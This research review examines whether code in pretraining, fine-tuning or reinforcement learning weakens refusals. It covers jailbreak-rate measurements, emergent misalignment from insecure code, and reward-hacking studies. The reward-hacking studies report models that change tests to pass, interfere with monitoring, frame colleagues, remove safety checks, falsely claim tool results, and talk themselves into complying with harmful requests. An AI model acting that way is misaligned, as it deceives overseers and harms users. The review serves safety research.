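In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 corpora to test whether small experiments can predict which data will produce the best larger model. Their largest models had a billion parameters, and they trained three of these on each corpus. Five of the corpora are versions of Dolma 1.7, an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. One is the full collection. Of the other four, one omits code, one omits both code and mathematics, one omits Reddit posts, and one omits Flan, a set of tasks written as instructions with answers.

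Every billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, whatever the corpus. The models without code were therefore trained on more of the other data, which is the tradeoff a developer faces. Code Llama and Llama 2, by contrast, differ in their total amount of training.

These models originally had no safety training. Chang and colleagues made two safety-trained versions of each of the 75 largest, which gives six safety-trained models per corpus. About 13% of the 866,138 fine-tuning examples came from safety datasets. The researchers sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 replies to each. Another model, WildGuard, classified each coherent reply as a refusal or not.

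Chang and colleagues studied whether two training runs on the same data would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They did not test the effect of code, so the comparison below uses the average they report for each of the 25 corpora.

| Pretraining data | Replies without a refusal, according to the judge | After correcting for the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full Dolma 1.7 | 54.5% | 28.7% |
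| Without Reddit | 53.8% | 28.4% |
| Without code | 53.6% | 28.2% |
| Without code and mathematics | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Without Flan | 50.8% | 26.7% |

The correction is large because WildGuard often misclassifies refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 400 replies by hand and confirmed only about 53% of those WildGuard had marked as non-refusals, although it had caught nearly all of the real non-refusals. They therefore multiplied each rate by the confirmed share, calculated separately for the two sources of jailbreaks.

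Both versions without code had slightly lower rates than the full corpus, which is consistent with Geiping and colleagues' suspicion. But leaving out Reddit lowered the rate by nearly as much as leaving out code, and leaving out Flan lowered it by four times as much.

### Could the difference be chance?

Chang and colleagues measured how much these averages vary for reasons unrelated to the corpus. Pretraining again with a new seed shifts a model's rate by a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and reordering the post-training examples adds another 2.1. For a corpus with n pretraining runs, each safety-trained m times, the standard error of the average is

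√(2.7² / n + 2.1² / (n × m))

With three runs and two versions of each, the standard error for one corpus is 1.8 points. The standard error of a difference between two corpora is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about five points either way.

The estimated effect of including code is therefore an increase of 0.9 points (interval −4.1 to +5.9). For code and mathematics together, it is an increase of 2.6 points (interval −2.4 to +7.6). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, nor is the larger difference for Flan.

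Using all five versions gives a slightly more precise estimate. The average rate for the three corpora with code is within half a point of the average for the two without, and the difference has a standard error of 1.6 points. However, this comparison assumes that removing Reddit, Flan and mathematics has no effect on the rate, which may be wrong.

If training on code raised the rate by five points, an experiment of this size would detect the increase only about half the time. The increase would have to be about seven points for an 80% chance of detection.

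Still, the interval makes a large effect unlikely for models of this size and a corpus with this much code. At the upper end of the interval, code would raise the judge's rate by about six points. The increase would be roughly three points using human labels, if the judge is equally accurate on both groups of models.

That assumption is hard to check. Chang and colleagues tested whether the judge's accuracy depended on the corpus and found no clear sign that it did, but they had only about 16 hand-labelled replies per corpus. They warn that this result is not evidence that the judge makes the same errors on every corpus.

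### Some other changes mattered much more

The choice of corpus can greatly affect how often jailbreaks work, even when code isn't the cause. Across the 25 corpora, the jailbreak success rate, as scored by the judge, ranged from 46.4% to 66.4%. Both extremes came from filtered collections of web pages with no separate code source. This 20-point gap is far larger than the noise, so which pages a filter keeps can evidently matter more than whether the developer adds a collection of code.

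The corpus accounts for about half of the variation between models when WildGuard is the judge, but 23% when Qwen3Guard is. Under Qwen3Guard, the individual pretraining run accounts for 49%. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest caution about ranking corpora by safety using a single judge.

Changing the safety data had a larger effect than leaving out code. Chang and colleagues took models from three of the corpora and replaced the safety examples in fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. The judge's rate, which they had expected to rise, fell from 49% to 25% on one corpus and from about 52% to 36% and 38% on the other two. A developer worried about jailbreaks written in prose would probably reduce them more by choosing better safety data than by removing code.

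Leaving out code also had no obvious effect on *which* jailbreaks worked. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 for different runs on the same corpus, and 0.779 for different corpora. Most of the drop therefore came from repeating pretraining, and little from changing the data.

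Models trained on the Dolma corpus were fairly typical with or without code, at least on these prompts. Those trained on the full corpus had an average correlation of 0.792 with models from other corpora, slightly above the overall figure. For models trained on Dolma without code, the average was 0.801, the highest of all 25 corpora. If code gave models a distinctive set of weaknesses, the models trained on full Dolma should have stood apart from those trained only on web pages.

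The results also give little support to the idea that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. Across the 25 corpora, models with higher average scores on ten multiple-choice tests tended to refuse more often (the correlation between score and failure to refuse was −0.41). Chang and colleagues did not calculate an interval for this figure, and they note that one corpus is an outlier. The tests also don't measure the ability to read programs or ciphers, which matters for many attacks.

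### How far the result carries

This comparison is best suited to testing the claim that code makes models less likely to refuse in general. If code did this, the effect should also appear in prose jailbreaks, where it was at most modest. Harmful requests with no disguise would provide a cleaner test. Chang and colleagues sent 1,240 of these to every model and released the judge's labels for each prompt, so researchers could do this test without training or running any models.

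The comparison barely tests the narrower claim that models trained on code learn to read formats that their safety training doesn't cover. Even if these models were much more likely to comply with requests written as programs, their average compliance across thousands of prose jailbreaks could look almost the same as that of models trained without code.

The amount of code in training also limits what these results can show. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier release of the corpus, lists code as one of several kinds of content, alongside web pages, scientific papers, books, social media and encyclopedias. The training runs were also short by current standards. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture contains about 409 billion tokens of code, four times as many tokens as these models were trained on in total. An effect that appears only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens of code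 would not show up in these models.

Model size matters for a similar reason. Magnusson and colleagues found that standard programming tests were too hard to give useful accuracy scores for their smaller models, and even a billion-parameter model may program too poorly to follow many requests written as programs. Models this small are also poor at refusing. Chang and colleagues found that twelve such models, trained on one of the web corpora, refused only 70–78% of plain harmful requests, according to the judge.

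The models trained "without code" were still trained on some. Web pages contain code snippets, and every model's fine-tuning examples included programming tasks. The version of Dolma without code may also have kept Algebraic Stack, which is classed as a mathematical source but consists of mathematical code. The experiment therefore compares models trained on more code with models trained on less, and a small amount may be enough to produce whatever effect code has.

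### What similar experiments can add

No other published experiment appears to vary the amount of code in pretraining and then measure refusals or jailbreaks. Researchers have changed pretraining data in other ways to improve safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, added examples of refusals. The closest experiment uses mathematical text instead of code.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a billion-parameter model trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two sources were web text, and the others were mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, and safety text that included critiques of harmful answers. They then gave all six copies the same post-training.

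After supervised fine-tuning, the copies' refusal rates were within about one point of each other. Preference training on general-purpose data then lowered those rates by different amounts. Averaged over three tests of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the ordinary web-text copy and by 24.0 points for the safety-text copy. The mathematical copy and the remaining three kept their refusals little or no better than the web-text copy. Late training on mathematics therefore gave little or no protection, though training on code could have a different effect.

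A difference in pretraining can stay hidden after fine-tuning and appear only in the next stage, so researchers studying code should measure refusals after each stage. Chang and colleagues tested their models after preference training, when such a difference could have appeared.

Lu and colleagues also found that safety text gave this protection only when it came at the end of pretraining. If the same is true of code, spreading it throughout the corpus may have a different effect from concentrating it at the end. Developers now concentrate some code at the end, as in Olmo 3's midtraining, and a test with Dolma alone can't show the effect of doing so.

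### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would vary three things at once: the share of code in pretraining, whether the safety examples are all in prose or partly in code, and whether the harmful requests are in prose or code. Each pretraining corpus should have the same total number of tokens, and the two sets of safety examples should contain the same requests and the same number of refusals. Using at least three code shares, such as 0%, 10% and 30%, would help because the first few percent might produce most of the effect.

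The main quantity to measure is the interaction, meaning how much the gap in attack success between code-formatted and prose requests grows as the share of code in pretraining rises. In an invented example, attacks on a model trained with 10% code succeed on 50% of code-formatted requests and 38% of prose ones, a gap of 12 points. With 30% code, the rates are 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points, so the interaction is 18 points. A result like this would be good evidence that more code makes models more vulnerable to code-formatted requests while leaving their vulnerability to prose requests almost unchanged.

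Comparisons with the 0% corpus need particular care because a model that has seen almost no code may misunderstand requests written as programs. Researchers should therefore also test the models with harmless requests in the same formats. The most informative comparison is between models that were trained on different shares of code but handle the harmless programs about equally well.

To control for general capability, the experiment also needs a corpus that has no extra code but makes models equally capable, perhaps through added mathematics. The possible explanations would then predict different results.

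| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Code lets models read formats that their safety training misses | With safety examples in prose, the gap between formats grows with the code share. Adding safety examples in code mostly removes this growth. |
| Code makes models less likely to refuse in general | Attacks in plain prose succeed more often as the code share rises, with either set of safety examples. |
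| Code matters only because it makes models more capable | The equally capable models without extra code show the same increase. |
| Safety data contains too little code, and the code share hardly matters | The gap between formats is similar at every code share where models can read the programs. Safety examples in code close it. |

More than one explanation could be right, in which case the experiment would show how large each effect is.

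The noise formula gives an estimate of how many pretraining runs this would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two corpora, researchers need about

n = 2 × (2.7² + 2.1² / m) × 2.8² / d²

runs of each corpus, where m is again the number of safety-trained versions per run. The factor 2.8 combines the usual 5% threshold for significance with the 80% chance of detection.

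| True difference | Runs per corpus, one version of each | Runs per corpus, two versions of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 6 |
| 3 points | 21 | 17 |
| 2 points | 46 | 38 |
| 1 point | 184 | 149 |

Confirming a difference as small as the 0.9 points seen with Dolma would take about 184 runs per corpus, even with two versions of every run. That is hardly worth doing, since an effect that small would matter little in practice. Six runs per corpus would be a reasonable compromise.

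These run counts apply to a single request format. Measuring an interaction requires two rates from each model, but some of the noise cancels because each model serves as its own control. If the two rates are equally noisy and have a correlation of ρ across models trained on the same corpus, the number of runs changes by a factor of 2 × (1 − ρ), so it stays the same when ρ is 0.5 and doubles when ρ is zero. Testing whether safety examples in code remove the interaction could require up to twice as many runs as measuring one interaction, because it compares two.

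Researchers can't avoid the noise by reusing a random seed. Chang and colleagues twice repeated a pretraining run from its original seed, but tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic made the runs diverge from the first step. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 on individual prompts, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds.

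Smaller models wouldn't work well either. On one of the web corpora, 78% of replies from models with 150 million parameters contained no refusal, compared with 49% for models with a billion. The higher rate leaves less room to detect an increase, and the smaller models would be even worse at reading programs.

A well-funded laboratory could probably afford a billion-parameter version of the experiment. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours of H200 processor time to pretrain one model, 30 to post-train it, and two to generate and judge its replies. Safety-training each run twice would therefore take much less processor time than pretraining more models. Six runs each for the three code shares and the equally capable control would take about 21,000 hours in total, less than twice what their whole study used. They cite a 7-billion-parameter project in which each run took about 15,000 hours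 on older A100 chips, so the same 24 runs at that size would take about 360,000 hours.

A first test would cost much less if it used the safety-trained models whose weights Chang and colleagues have released, including the six trained on full Dolma and the six trained on Dolma without code. Researchers could send all twelve the same harmful requests in prose and as programs, along with harmless ones. Generating and judging the replies would take about a day on a single H200. If ρ is around 0.5, the two groups' gaps between formats would have to differ by about five points to be detectable. CodeAttack's success rates changed by tens of points between formats in several larger models, so a five-point difference is plausible. The main risk is that models this small can't follow the programs at all, which their replies to the harmless requests would show.

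## Does fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on code weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless code, mathematics or prose can weaken its refusals. No published study appears to compare code with an equal amount of prose, so it is unclear whether code weakens them more. Results for reinforcement learning on coding tasks conflict. In a series of experiments, models trained on insecure code misbehaved on unrelated questions, but this is a different problem from coercion.

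### How harmless training can undo refusals

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals, and a harmless dataset usually contains nothing that would preserve those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suggested that the model may forget its safety training as its weights change (catastrophic forgetting), or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with staying harmless.

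They fine-tuned two assistants on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of general instructions with answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that got the worst score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
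| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, so a study of code and a study of prose can get different results just because these settings differed.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage comes from the content of the data or from fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,624 examples from each of the same two datasets, using five random seeds. Compliance with 440 harmful requests rose substantially in every case. Training one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, on its own answers to the harmless questions did far less damage.

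The model's own answers to harmless questions were presumably nearly all helpful too, so the lack of refusals in the data can't explain most of the damage. The damage seems to depend more on how far the example answers differ from what the model would have written. If so, code in a familiar style might do little harm to a model that already programs well, while unfamiliar prose could do a lot.

The results also vary with the random seed: after four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the harmful requests.

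### Is code worse than other harmless data?

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training on harmless code can weaken refusals. Yong and Bach compared publicly released reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the models their developers had started from. The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%, as scored by a language model.

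One of these models learned to reason from programming problems, others from mathematics, and one series from just 1,000 science problems and puzzles. Training on code was therefore enough to cause the effect but not necessary. The comparison can't show which kind of data had the largest effect, because the models also differed in size, developer and training method.

When asked to classify the same requests, the reasoning models still labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. But in 20–60% of the cases where they complied, depending on the model, their reasoning had justified helping, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction. Yong and Bach did not find the usual phrases of this kind in the one training set they searched, so this behaviour seems to be a side effect of learning to reason. Adding 50 safety examples to that training set brought the refusal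 rate back above 95%.

Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics can also weaken refusals in models that don't reason at length. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although harmful data weakened them more. The effect depends on how a model learned to refuse. *Safety Pretraining* reports results from the same mathematics data for models that had all refused well beforehand. Those with safety examples in their pretraining became only marginally easier to attack, but the refusals of those that had learned safety only in instruction tuning weakened much more.

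The subject of fine-tuning data may matter as much as its format. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a general harmless dataset raised the average success rate of three automatic attacks by only 1.6 points, to 20.4%. Fine-tuning on legal and cybersecurity datasets made the model more vulnerable than fine-tuning on the general one. A code dataset with many security exercises could therefore weaken refusals because of its subject, even if code itself has no effect.

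Experiments with harmful data can't show whether code itself weakens refusals, because harmful content could weaken them in any format. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmful examples, the probability of opening a reply with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closest to a matched comparison of harmless training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on 5,000 programming problems, 6,000 Python functions, 6,000 C# functions and 6,000 general questions with answers. As long as the models stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned, whichever dataset they were trained on. But an answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers did not report whether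 the models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune separate copies of one assistant on equal amounts of harmless code or harmless prose, with several random seeds, and measure refusals before and after. Given the results on self-written answers, they should also choose datasets that the model predicts about equally well before fine-tuning. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of unfamiliar data for an effect of code.

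### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The models then began to praise dictators, suggest committing crimes, and give other malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

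The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

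Two controls help to identify the cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither kind of training made the models misbehave in this way.

The secure-code control rules out code itself as the cause, at least in this amount. The teaching control contained nearly the same flawed programs, so the flaws alone weren't enough either. The difference was the apparent intent, because giving a student a flawed program on request is helpful, while slipping one to an unsuspecting user is malicious. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user this way, and to have applied it in other situations.

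The evidence that intent matters is good for the original models but weak for Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. Nadaf repeated both kinds of training on it and sampled 400 answers from each resulting version. Versions trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the teaching data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training update did push the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no educational purpose, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two datasets had in common.

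### The same effect without code

Emergent misalignment doesn't require code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in every domain, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not.

When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. They attribute the difference to how they produced the data and to the code-trained model's tendency to reply with code, which their judge didn't count as misaligned. The results therefore don't support the idea that code is especially dangerous, though they don't show that it is safer either.

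Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models and found a feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. It was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers leads it to imitate an unpleasant one.

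Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. He compared the model's activity on prompts that described a speaker as reckless with its activity on prompts that described the same speaker as careful. The differences were largely shared across four domains, one of which was code. Blocking these differences throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. This fits the view that insecure code is one of several ways to bring out the same character.

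Flawed code written by humans seems to cause much less misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public repositories, and again found less than 1% misalignment in models that stayed coherent. This may be because the programmers had presumably made honest mistakes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in prose. They identified web documents that strongly activated the relevant features, many of them stories about villains. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did. Betley and colleagues' data also had the form of an assistant answering a user, so pretraining on ordinary repositories, bugs included, seems unlikely to have the effect they found.

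### Misbehaving unprompted and giving in to a request

A model with emergent misalignment may recommend a crime to a user who only said they were bored. This isn't coercion, because the user didn't ask for anything harmful.

Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model misbehaved more on ordinary questions but was much more likely to refuse direct requests for harm.

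Later work confirms that a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of problems in a few areas. In about half of the misaligned answers, it recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. That is alarming, but the model did not show the general malice of models trained on bad advice.

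The two problems may still be related. The feature for dubious characters also responds strongly to role-play jailbreaks. A model in which this feature is already active could be more vulnerable to them, but that is a guess. Researchers would have to test it by sending the same jailbreaks to models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code.

### Does cheating on tests lead to other misconduct?

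In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model can pass the tests that earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by changing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Code training environments offer plenty of opportunity for reward hacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to exploit the tests, it passed 22.4% of the tasks with a program that behaved differently from the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% of the tasks.

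MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this directly because the models and environments were private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and programming-contest problems. They told the models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 artificial documents used in earlier training.

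Most of the models learned to cheat, but the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. The table shows the four runs in which models trained on the documents learned to cheat without hints in the prompt.

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague | Interfered with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
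| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model that could cheat was clearly more misaligned than the version that couldn't. The evidence was weaker for the smaller model, because the version that couldn't cheat had also become slightly more misaligned. The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. Given both documents and hints, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat, but its overall misalignment fell significantly.

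In the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS-120B, misalignment rose after training on the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Some of the later misconduct may therefore come from those documents rather than from cheating on code.

Wang and colleagues studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks by changing the tests, because its grader didn't detect the changes. A copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that blocked it. Both models trained on the same tasks, so the difference must come from what the grader rewarded.

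*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on a separate set of programming problems that no honest solution could pass. Its rate of openly malicious answers to unrelated questions stayed near zero, but it took harmful actions slightly more often in a test where it worked as an agent inside a company.

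Khursheed and colleagues also trained some versions to follow a written set of rules, including rules against cheating and lying. One of these lied more often after the training that rewarded cheating. But it also lied more after a control run of reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which had not been made easy to cheat on, so rewarding cheating may not explain the increase.

### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

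The findings on cheating don't show that a model has become easier to jailbreak. To test that, researchers need to compare its responses to harmful requests before and after training, and the few studies that do so disagree.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models better at mathematics and programming and left their harmfulness essentially unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning consistently made them more harmful. Rewarding code that runs correctly instead of correct mathematics changed harmfulness only slightly. The difference between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one was also small.

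The study's explanation depends on a penalty, common in reinforcement learning, that keeps the model's output probabilities close to their starting values. If harmful answers earn no extra reward, training does little to make them more likely, and the penalty limits accidental drift towards them. The explanation also requires the reward to be largely unrelated to unsafe output, which might not be true for tasks such as writing code to exploit security flaws.

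Yong and Bach found the opposite in models that other developers had released. Two of the model families they tested had been trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and these too gave harmful answers to at least 60% of the requests. Their developers may have trained them for longer or used a weaker penalty, but nobody has tested whether this explains the different results. For one of the two families, that training used only mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about code.

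Reinforcement learning can remove refusals when it rewards harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalized it for answering the same kind of request in plain language. After 60 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. Openly malicious answers to unrelated questions again stayed near zero, which is further evidence that refusing harmful requests and behaving well in general are separate.

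The researchers also tested formats absent from this training. Harmful answers rose somewhat when they rewrote the requests as code, but barely when they turned them into a fictional scene. The training had presented harmful requests only as mathematics, so its effect carried over partly to another formal notation and hardly at all to prose. Ordinary training on code doesn't reward harmful answers, so this result is weak evidence of how often such training weakens refusals. But it suggests that when training weakens refusals in one formal notation, a test in plain English could miss the change.

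## What does code in pretraining do for reasoning and instruction following?

A moderate amount of code in pretraining seems to improve reasoning in ordinary language by a few percent, with clearer gains in arithmetic and in tasks that need formal output. Large amounts make a model worse at recalling facts. The benefit for programming is much bigger, since small models trained without code can hardly program. There is very little direct evidence about instruction following. The controlled studies only tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to current assistants.

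### An early guess about GPT-3.5

In 2022, Fu and Khot speculated that training on code was at least partly why OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models were more capable than the earlier GPT-3 models, according to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024). Fu and Khot thought code training had probably improved step-by-step reasoning and the ability to connect distant parts of a text.

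The guess was reasonable, but comparing released models could not confirm it because they differ in too many other ways. The comparisons also had conflicting results. Petty and colleagues cite one in which models trained on code were better at keeping track of things described in a text, and another that found no benefit on tasks taken from cognitive psychology.

A developer choosing a data mixture needs to know how the effect changes with the share of code. Comparing two models can't show this, even if they are as closely related as Llama 2 and Code Llama, which also differ in their total training.

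### A first comparison with and without code

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing PanGu models trained only on text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before instruction tuning.

| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
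|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Law | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

On the four tests that don't involve code, the model trained on code beat the text-only model of the same size by 2.6 points on average. Ma and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but much of it comes from the logic test, which seems to have been tiny. The three logic scores match 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so the gain on that test may be only one more correct answer.

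The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of code. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model of the same size on about 26.5 billion. More data of any kind might have produced a gain this small. The two models also differed in number of attention heads and optimizer settings.

The lead also disappeared after instruction tuning, which suggests it would be of little use in an assistant. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned both 2.6-billion-parameter models on the same instructions, some of which asked for code. The text-only model then averaged 34.8% on the four tests, and the model with code averaged 34.3%. The model with code was still far better at writing programs.

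### How large is the benefit for reasoning?

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran a much larger set of experiments, with 64 pretrained models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In the simplest experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the share of code. They tested reasoning in ordinary language with eleven benchmarks and world knowledge with two sets of factual questions. The changes below are relative to the model trained without code.

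| Code share | Reasoning in language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Most of the gain remains | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These percentages are relative, so the absolute changes are smaller. If the model without code answered half of the reasoning questions correctly, a gain of 3.4% would bring it to 51.7%. There was only one model for each code share, so chance could explain part of a difference this small. The losses in world knowledge at high code shares are too large to attribute to chance, and they are plausible because the code replaced an equal amount of text that might have contained facts.

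Programming performance improved far more. The model trained without code scored zero on the Python tests, and scores rose steadily as the share of code increased. The model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code.

The study's abstract gives a larger figure for reasoning, a relative gain of 8.2%. This comes from a two-stage recipe, with a mixture of half code and half text followed by 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. Code made up about 30% of the total. Compared with a text-only model, this recipe also improved world knowledge by about 4% and programming twelvefold.

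Some of the 8.2% gain probably comes from the order of the data. A model trained on half code and half text throughout gained only 3.2% in reasoning over the text-only model. The main comparison included no model trained on text in two stages, so we can't tell how much the second stage would have helped without any code. A gain of about 3% is therefore a safer estimate of what code itself contributed, and it is close to the 3.4% from the simpler experiment.

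Some of the study's figures also conflict. In one comparison of world knowledge, the recipe that started with half code was 21% ahead of one that started with only code. Two other comparisons imply a lead of about 4%. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Code seems to help at the end of pretraining too. Aryabumi and colleagues continued one model on 40 billion tokens of higher-quality data, once with 20% code and once without any. Reasoning improved only with code, by 3.6%. World knowledge improved by 10.1% with code and 3.1% without it. Again, each figure seems to rest on a single run.

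The kind of code also mattered. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of it with artificial programming problems whose solutions had been checked improved reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%. In the two-stage recipe, where models also trained on plenty of text, the same data improved reasoning by only about 2% but programming by at least 35%.

### Replacing prose or adding to it

A developer can make room for code by removing prose, or can keep all the prose and train for longer. Petty and colleagues tested both with models of 374 million parameters, using five random seeds for each mixture. In what they call the competitive setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less prose. In the additive setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens of prose, and the total rose with the code share *m*:

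total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

At a code share of 50%, a competitive model trained on 66 billion tokens each of code and prose, and an additive model trained on 132 billion of each. The researchers also trained prose-only models on the same total number of tokens as the additive models. Without these prose-only models, any benefit of adding code could be due to longer training.

Code helped most when the answer had a formal structure. In one test, the models had to turn English sentences into logical expressions and apply familiar grammar in new positions. In straight-line fits to the results, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points as the code share went from 0% to 100% in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 points in the additive one. No additive model had more than 50% code, so the second figure extrapolates well beyond the data. Based on these fits, going from 0% to 20% code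 would raise accuracy by about 3 points in either setting.

Multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. In the competitive setting, accuracy peaked at 40–50% code and then fell.

However, models trained on more code were less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, understanding implied answers and answering general knowledge questions. This happened even in the additive setting, where code was added without removing any prose. On the harder passive sentences, additive models did worse than prose-only models trained on the same total amount of data, so for this task, adding prose would have been better than adding code.

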